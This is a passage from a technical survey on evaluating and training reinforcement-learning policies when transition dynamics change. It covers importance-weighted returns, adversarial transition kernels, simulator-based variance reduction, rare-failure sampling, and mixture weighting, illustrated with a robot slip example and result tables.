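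DARC's theoretical guarantee is that the policy it learns is close to the best for the target environment if that best policy earns a similar return in the practice environment. In the main tests, three tasks used simulated robots with a joint broken only in the target environment, and a fourth added an obstacle there. DARC collected ten practice transitions for each target transition. On three of the four tasks, it matched or beat training directly in the target environment, with 5 to 10 times fewer target transitions. An alternative that weighted the practice data by the learned ratios did much worse.

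The obstacle task partly violates the support condition, since bouncing off the obstacle is impossible during practice. Like the moved obstacles described earlier, the task tests training, not evaluation. Eysenbach and colleagues say their main limitation is that the practice environment must have enough randomness. Deterministic simulators pose the same problem for the 2021 study.

### Recent tests and replacements

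A more recent attempt to use learned ratios failed despite having far more data. In *Completion-Aware Cross-Fidelity Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Line Bus Holding*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) trained a policy that sets how long buses wait at stops, to keep the buses evenly spaced. They had about 3.3 million transitions from the target environment, a detailed traffic simulation, and ran further training in a faster, simpler simulator.

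They fitted classifiers for the ratio between the two, but these did not generalise to held-out data, so they gave every simulator transition a weight of 1. Their final policy reduced passengers' travel and waiting time by 3.7 per cent compared with a version that lacked one hand-written rule for holding lightly loaded buses, but the learned ratios played no part in that gain. The classifiers may have failed because the 3.3 million transitions came from only 240 simulated episodes and each state consisted of 229 numbers. A classifier could easily have learned to recognise particular episodes instead of differences in dynamics.

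Checking the classifier on held-out data matters because the usual diagnostics can miss a bad one. *Beyond IPS* (2026) uses a classifier to estimate ratios between advertising policies and monitors the effective sample size, but warns that this number is only as reliable as the classifier's probabilities and input features. In the slip example, a classifier that did not see whether the robot slipped could not tell the two floors apart. Every ratio would be 1, so 1,000 runs would appear to have an effective sample size of 1,000, and the estimate would be −5.

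Newer evaluation methods rely less on the transition ratio or don't use it at all. Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, point out that the ratio can be zero or infinite when both environments are deterministic. They fit the value function to real data and use the simulator only to cancel some of the noise. For each real state and action, they reset the simulator to that state, take the same action and calculate the simulated error. They subtract λ times this error from the real error, then add back λ times the average simulated error over many simulator runs.

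The two simulated terms cancel in expectation, so a bad simulator adds no bias, and with the best λ it cannot increase the variance. But the cancellation requires the ratio of state-action frequencies between the two environments, which the proof assumes is known exactly, so an error in that ratio would introduce some bias. The simulator also cannot remove the randomness of the real next state, because its random draws are independent. On several simulated robot tasks, Hemo and colleagues report that the method matched or beat approaches that mix real and simulated data.

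If engineers can run the policy on the robot a few dozen times, they can avoid ratios. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) pairs each real trial with a simulated one and uses the average difference to correct the average of many more simulated trials. In one experiment with 60 pairs and 700 extra simulations, the real and simulated outcomes had a correlation of 0.70. The variance of the differences was 0.054, compared with 0.104 for the real outcomes, so each pair gave as much information as almost two real trials.

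The benefit depends on that correlation. In another experiment, where the correlation was −0.05, using the simulator raised the variance from 0.014 to 0.029. Scaling the simulated outcomes by a suitable λ, as Hemo and colleagues do, would have prevented this increase.

An approximate measure of relevance can be enough for training. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates how far transitions from a second environment depart from the target's dynamics, discards the worst and gives more weight to those that fit best. This only requires ranking the transitions roughly correctly, whereas an unbiased estimate of the return requires the ratios themselves.

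### An adversary supplies no samples

Every method so far in this section needs data from both environments. We can collect such data with a robot, but not when a hypothetical adversary perturbs the environment, because there are then no examples labelled Q for training the classifier.

*Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) evaluates policies against such an adversary using only data from the true environment. It estimates P by maximum likelihood, which for a finite number of states means counting how often each state and action led to each next state. It then lets an adversary change these probabilities within a cap on the ratio Q/P, and finds the worst value using Bellman equations rather than trajectory weights.

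Their main contribution is to restrict the adversary to the features that an expert expects to change. In a simulation of sepsis treatment with 1,440 states, the policy's estimated value was −0.04 in the true environment, on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for discharge. With ratios capped at 1.25, the estimate fell to −0.94 when the adversary could alter everything and to −0.66 when it could alter only the behaviour of glucose levels. The restriction made much less difference on a small grid with a cliff. With a cap of 2.5, the value there was −1,448 without the restriction and −1,416 with it, compared with −1,136 in the true environment.

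Singh and colleagues present the higher values as evidence that their method is less conservative. But the restricted adversary chooses from a subset of the other adversary's options, so its worst case could not have been lower, apart from estimation error. The tests do not compare either estimate with the policy's actual value under changed glucose dynamics or a more slippery cliff, so they cannot show which is more accurate. Counting also assigns zero probability to next states missing from the data, so the adversary cannot use them.

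*Hybrid Cross-domain Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Le Pham Van, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same lack of samples when training policies. It aims to train a policy that does well in the worst environment near the true one, using a small dataset from the true environment and a simulator with somewhat different dynamics. Earlier methods for combining two data sources compare them directly, for instance with DARC's classifiers. This comparison would measure how the simulator differs from the true environment, but not how it differs from the worst-case environment, because there are no data from the worst case.

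Their algorithm, HYDRO, instead estimates the gap in performance between the simulator and the worst kernel in an uncertainty set around the true one. It filters out simulator transitions whose estimates are too uncertain and trains more often on those with a small gap. Le Pham Van and colleagues report that HYDRO produced more robust policies than existing methods across a range of tasks. The simulator makes up for the small dataset, but the worst kernel is still a mathematical distortion of P, which the algorithm must estimate from the true environment's data.

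## Comparison with perturbing the environment directly

An engineer who wants to know how a robot copes with a wet floor could wet the floor or simulate a wet one. Either way, the policy runs under Q, so the engineer doesn't have to reweight the returns. Reweighting is worth its difficulties only if there is some obstacle to perturbing the environment directly.

### Reasons to leave the environment alone

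One obstacle to perturbing a real environment is danger. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) calls any real-world training "too expensive, dangerous and time-intensive", and deliberate disturbances would add to the risk. The paper's remedy is to train in a simulator, where a fall does no damage. Danger is therefore a reason to prefer reweighting only when the engineer has no simulator that can reproduce the perturbation.

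Some simulators cannot be edited, as in the off-transition setting of Chen and colleagues. Nobody can edit a log of past runs either.

Direct perturbation can also need more interaction with the environment. RARL, an algorithm by Pinto and colleagues, trains a second agent, the adversary, to disturb the robot. It alternates between improving the robot's policy against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed policy, and collects new runs for both phases. Reusing the robot's own runs avoids collecting the runs that train the adversary.

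Timings from Andam and colleagues give a rough idea of the time saved, although their adversaries falsify observations instead of changing transitions. On the HalfCheetah task, Advis trained in 34 per cent less time than SA-ATLA and 63 per cent less than PA-ATLA, both of which train a separate adversary. These figures are for a version of Advis with batches close in size to those of the other methods. The main version was faster still, but it collected data from five parallel environments instead of two. It even trained faster than plain PPO, which does no robust training, so batch size and parallel collection clearly affect these times. Avoiding an adversary explains only part of the difference, since SA-Reg trains no adversary and still took 87 per cent as long as SA-ATLA.

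Finding the worst perturbation by direct testing can take more computing than training. Andam and colleagues needed about 8,292 CPU-hours per task to test six methods against learned attackers, or roughly 36 minutes per attacker. Reweighting an existing log for another candidate kernel takes very little computing, though the estimate may be useless.

Pinto and colleagues also warn that very large disturbing forces make learning unstable. In the extreme case, the adversary always prevents the robot from succeeding, so the robot has nothing to learn from. This is a weak reason to prefer reweighting, because a strong perturbation also makes the weights unstable.

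### What direct runs provide

Direct runs have no weight variance, which is their main advantage. Doubling the horizon of the slip example to 100 steps raises the standard error of 1,000 direct runs only from 0.09 to 0.13, but it squares the second moment of the weights.

Direct runs also reach states that the true environment never visits. In the example where the wet floor could short-circuit the motor, the policy's value is −47.3. A hundred direct runs would estimate it with a standard error of about 4.6, and ten would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one motor failure.

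A physical test can reveal a failure that nobody anticipated, but a simulator can do so only if its physics already includes the cause. Running a policy in an altered simulator therefore avoids the noise from reweighting, but the analyst may still have chosen the wrong Q.

### Learning a bad kernel and sampling from it

Testing a policy directly in a perturbed environment still requires choosing a perturbation. RARL searches for one by training an adversary to push on chosen points of a simulated robot, such as a walker's feet, with a reward that is the negative of the robot's. Because the environment is simulated, the adversary could also do things the robot can't, such as change the friction in the middle of a run.

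Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds. On the four harder of their five tasks, RARL had a higher average reward than the standard algorithm it builds on, even when nothing disturbed the robot during the test. Both methods trained for the same number of iterations, but RARL may have used more data because each of its iterations also includes runs for training the adversary. Unlike RARL, Advis and EWoK gave up some reward in the true environment.

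Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, trains a neural network that acts as the transition kernel itself. Given a state and action, the network outputs a probability for each next state. Leaving out discounting, and writing ω for the network's parameters, the gradient of the policy's value is

∇J(ω) = E_Q[Σₜ V(sₜ₊₁) · ∇ log Q(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)].

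This is the policy-gradient formula with next states in place of actions. The adversary changes ω in the opposite direction, which makes transitions to low-valued states more likely. The expectation is over runs sampled from the current Q, so the formula needs no trajectory weights.

Those runs take place in a fitted model, not a physically altered environment. Bossens first runs a random policy in the original environment and estimates P from the recorded transitions. The adversary starts from this estimate, and all later training takes place inside the model. An engineer can therefore sample from a perturbed kernel without altering the real environment, but must depend on a fitted model to do so.

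The adversary has a budget for each state and action, measured by the sum of absolute differences between its probabilities and the estimated ones. With S states, A actions and n recorded visits, the budget is

√((2/n) · log(2ˢSA/δ)),

where 1 − δ is the confidence that the true kernel lies in the set. For a grid with 25 cells and four actions, at 90 per cent confidence, this is about √(48.5/n). Two distributions can differ by at most 2 on this measure, so after 12 visits or fewer the adversary may choose any next-state distribution at all, including one that favours cells the agent never reached from there.

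An earlier algorithm recalculated the worst kernel at every update. Bossens argues that this makes learning difficult, because a small change in the estimated values can abruptly redirect transitions throughout the environment. The next table compares his adversary, which changes the kernel gradually, with a version that switches immediately to the worst kernel for the same objective, and with training on the estimated kernel alone. The policies must also keep a safety cost within a limit, and the score drops by 500 points for each unit over it.

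| Test | Gradual adversary | Immediate worst case | No adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory management | −3,059 | 32 | −3,977 |
| Navigation 1, less reliable moves | −77 | −191 | −134 |
| Navigation 1, altered transitions | −72 | −274 | −124 |
| Navigation 2, less reliable moves | −48 | −317 | −259 |
| Navigation 2, worst-case moves after a failed action | −1,437 | −1,451 | −1,682 |

In the first navigation task, jumping to the worst case was worse than having no adversary. Its policies stayed within the safety limit but never found the goal. This supports the warning about strong disturbances, but the inventory task gave the opposite result. Training with sudden changes oscillated there too, yet it produced by far the best policy. Bossens suggests that this task is more forgiving because the inventory can move from any level to any other. Of the six methods he tested, the gradual adversary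 came first in two tests and second in the other three.

Bossens and Nitanda extend this approach to continuous states. Their adversary adjusts the parameters of normally distributed transitions and samples from the adjusted distributions. They too found that strong changes to the kernel could gradually degrade the policy if the policy could not take large enough learning steps in response. To prevent this, they restart the schedule that limits the policy's steps whenever a kernel parameter moves by more than half the maximum distance allowed.

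One version of the algorithm allows a direct comparison with and without the adversary. These are the scores after the longer of two training periods, again with penalties for breaking safety limits. The worst score is the lowest across the perturbed test environments.

| Task | Mean, no adversary | Mean, adversary | Worst, no adversary | Worst, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 35.0 | 36.5 | −28.3 | 13.1 |
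| Inventory management | −838.0 | −838.0 | −938.8 | −939.7 |
| Three-dimensional inventory | −1,146 | −928 | −4,664 | −3,118 |

The adversary improved the worst score considerably in two tasks and made no difference in the third. But with a simpler way of enforcing the safety limits, adding the adversary lowered the mean score in the three-dimensional task from −1,139 to −2,198. So the benefit depends on the rest of the algorithm as well as on the perturbed runs.

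Bossens and Nitanda also prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples their method needs to reach an average error of ε grows as 1/ε³. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many samples. The proof assumes the adversary has exact gradients, so it does not count the samples needed to estimate them.

### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling can also run in the opposite direction. An analyst who wants to know how often a rare failure occurs in the true environment can simulate a worse one, where the failure is common, and weight the runs back. The weight is then 1/W, the inverse of the trajectory weight used so far:

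E_P[f] = E_Q[f/W].

*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2015) uses this method to train a cautious Tetris player. The objective is the CVaR of the score, which is the average score over the worst fraction α of games. With α = 0.01 and 200 games per update, only two games fall in that fraction, so the estimated gradient is very noisy.

They therefore propose changing the game's transition probabilities. The algorithm first plays a batch of ordinary games to estimate how the gradient's variance depends on the altered kernel's parameters, then picks the parameters that minimise that variance. It then plays games under the altered kernel and weights each game by the product of its per-step ratios P/Q, where P is the original transition probability and Q the altered one. Bad games are overrepresented under the altered kernel, so the cut-off for the worst 1 per cent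 must also be estimated from weighted games. To find it, the algorithm sorts the games from worst to best and adds up their weights until the sum reaches a fraction α of the total number of games.

With this change, training converged more than twice as fast. Tamar and colleagues point out that the method needs a simulator with altered transitions, which they consider easy to obtain given a simulator of the original system. The fixed simulators described earlier are exceptions.

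The slip example shows why this direction can work well. The probability that a dry run has 15 or more slips is 7.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about one run in 13,500. A batch of 1,000 dry runs usually contains no such run, and an estimate from that batch has a standard error 3.7 times the probability being estimated.

Now suppose the analyst simulates a floor where the robot slips with probability 0.3. More than half the runs have 15 or more slips. A run with exactly 15 has weight (0.1/0.3)¹⁵ × (0.9/0.7)³⁵ ≈ 0.00046, and each further slip multiplies the weight by 0.26. The estimate is the average weight over all runs, counting runs with fewer than 15 slips as zero. With 1,000 runs, its standard error is 6.4 per cent of the true probability. Direct sampling on the dry floor would need about 3.3 million runs to reach the same standard error.

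The weights themselves are unstable. A run with no slips has a weight of about 290,000, but it isn't a failure, so it contributes nothing to the failure estimate. The estimate's error depends on the variance of f/W, and here f = 0 in the runs with large weights. If the analyst used the same 1,000 runs to estimate the average number of slips on the dry floor, the true value would be 5 and the standard error 4.5. Ordinary dry runs would give a standard error of 0.07.

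The ideal is to sample each trajectory with probability proportional to Pr_P(τ)·|f(τ)|. If f never changes sign, f/W is then the same for every run and the estimate has zero variance. For a failure probability, this means sampling only runs that fail, each as often as it would occur among true failures. Doing this exactly requires already knowing the answer, but a kernel that makes typical failures common comes close. A kernel that causes an unusual kind of failure would not help, because ordinary failures would be rare in the sample and have large weights.

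By the same reasoning, reweighting runs from a different environment can be more precise than running the perturbed environment directly. To estimate the average number of slips on the wet floor, the best simple choice is to sample from a slightly wetter floor, with a slip probability of 0.216 instead of 0.20. After reweighting, 1,000 runs give a standard error of 0.018, a fifth of the figure for direct runs. This advantage depends on counting slips from zero and would disappear if the analyst counted steps without a slip instead.

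The support condition also applies when runs from the altered environment are reweighted to estimate returns in the true one. The altered environment must be able to produce every failure that can occur in the true one, but it may add new kinds. A run with a motor failure that is impossible on the dry floor gets weight zero and is merely wasted.

### Perturbing a little and reweighting the rest

An engineer who won't risk flooding the floor may still be willing to dampen it. The policy then runs under a mild perturbation, and the weights only have to correct for the remaining difference between the damp floor and the wet one. The table gives standard errors for 1,000 runs of the slip example, all weighted to a slip probability of 0.20.

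| Slip probability during the runs | Extra slips per run | Second moment | Ordinary | Self-normalised | Per-decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (dry) | 0 | 194 | 8.1 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 19 | 2.2 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 0.15 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 0.18 | 4 | 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 0.20 (wet) | 5 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Perturbing the environment halfway to the target removes almost all the instability, because the chi-squared divergence depends on the square of the remaining gap. If the robot slips with probability b during the runs and q in the target environment, the divergence per step is (q − b)²/(b(1 − b)). With q = 0.20, moving b from 0.10 to 0.15 lowers the divergence from 0.111 to 0.020, and the difference compounds over 50 steps.

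The permissible gap shrinks as runs get longer, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps. Over 500 steps, a slip probability b of 0.15 would give a second moment of about 16,000, and b would have to be about 0.183 to bring it back to 2.6.

A mild perturbation can also supply missing transitions. Suppose the motor fails with probability 0.002 per step on the damp floor and 0.01 on the wet one. About 95 of 1,000 damp runs would then contain a failure, and the per-step ratio at each failure would be 5. This is an easy way to restore the support condition in a simulator, but with real robots it means about 95 broken motors. The approach also fails if the system has a threshold. If water reaches the motor only on the wet floor, damp runs contain no more motor failures than dry ones.

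The engineer still has to know the mild kernel, because an error in its slip probability distorts the weights just as an error in P does. Conditions may also be harder to keep steady on a half-wet floor than on a dry one.

### Mixing runs from several kernels

Engineers often have runs from more than one environment, such as many dry runs and a few wet ones. They could weight each run by the kernel that produced it, but a dry run with 18 slips would then keep its weight of about 6,050. The mixture weighting of Metelli and colleagues, mentioned earlier, avoids this by treating the whole collection as one sample. If a share cⱼ of the runs comes from kernel Pⱼ, every run gets the weight

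Pr_Q(τ) / Σⱼ cⱼ Pr_Pⱼ(τ),

whichever kernel produced it. The average over the collection is still unbiased, because summing over the kernels gives each trajectory a total sampling probability equal to the denominator, which cancels. With the same policy throughout, the policy's factors cancel too. The program must multiply each kernel's probabilities along the whole run before adding them, since the sum does not split into per-step ratios.

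If a share c of the runs comes from Q, no weight can exceed 1/c, and the support condition holds automatically. With 950 dry runs and 50 wet ones, the largest possible weight is 20, and the run with 18 slips now has a weight just below that.

Averaging the 50 wet runs alone gives a standard error of 0.40. The self-normalised estimator with mixture weights lowers this to about 0.25, which would otherwise take about 127 wet runs. The ordinary estimator has a standard error of about 0.85, so an engineer who used it would be better off ignoring the dry runs. Unlike the plain average, the mixture also requires P and Q.

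Runs from the true environment help most when there are few runs from other environments. In the earlier mixture of 500 dry and 500 damp runs, the damp runs alone have an effective sample size of 189, and adding the dry runs raises it only to 206.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether anyone can run the policy under Q, and then on the size of the total change between the two environments over a run. In the next table, the total change is "small" if the chi-squared divergence per step times the number of steps is below about 2. The weights' second moment is then at most 7.4, so 1,000 runs have an effective sample size of at least 135. The dry-to-wet change stays within this limit for 18 steps.

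| Is a physical test at full strength safe? | Simulator | Horizon and size of perturbation | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, as often as needed | Not needed | Any | Run the policy in the perturbed environment |
| Yes, but only a few times | None, or one that cannot be edited | Any | Average the few direct runs; add true runs with mixture weights if P and Q are known |
| No | Editable, and includes the feared failure | Any | Run the policy in the altered simulator |
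| No, but a mild version is safe | None, or one that cannot be edited | Total change too large from the true environment but small from the mild one | Run the mild version and reweight the rest |
| No | None, or one that cannot be edited | Small total change | Reweight runs from the true environment |
| No | None, or one that cannot be edited | Long runs, modest change at each step | Use marginalised weights, and check for bias |
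| No | None, or one that cannot be edited | Long runs, large change at each step | Fit a model and run the policy under Q there; trajectory weights will be too noisy |
| No | None, or one without the feared failure | Any size, with transitions never seen in the data | Test the affected part separately or build a better simulator; reweighting cannot help |
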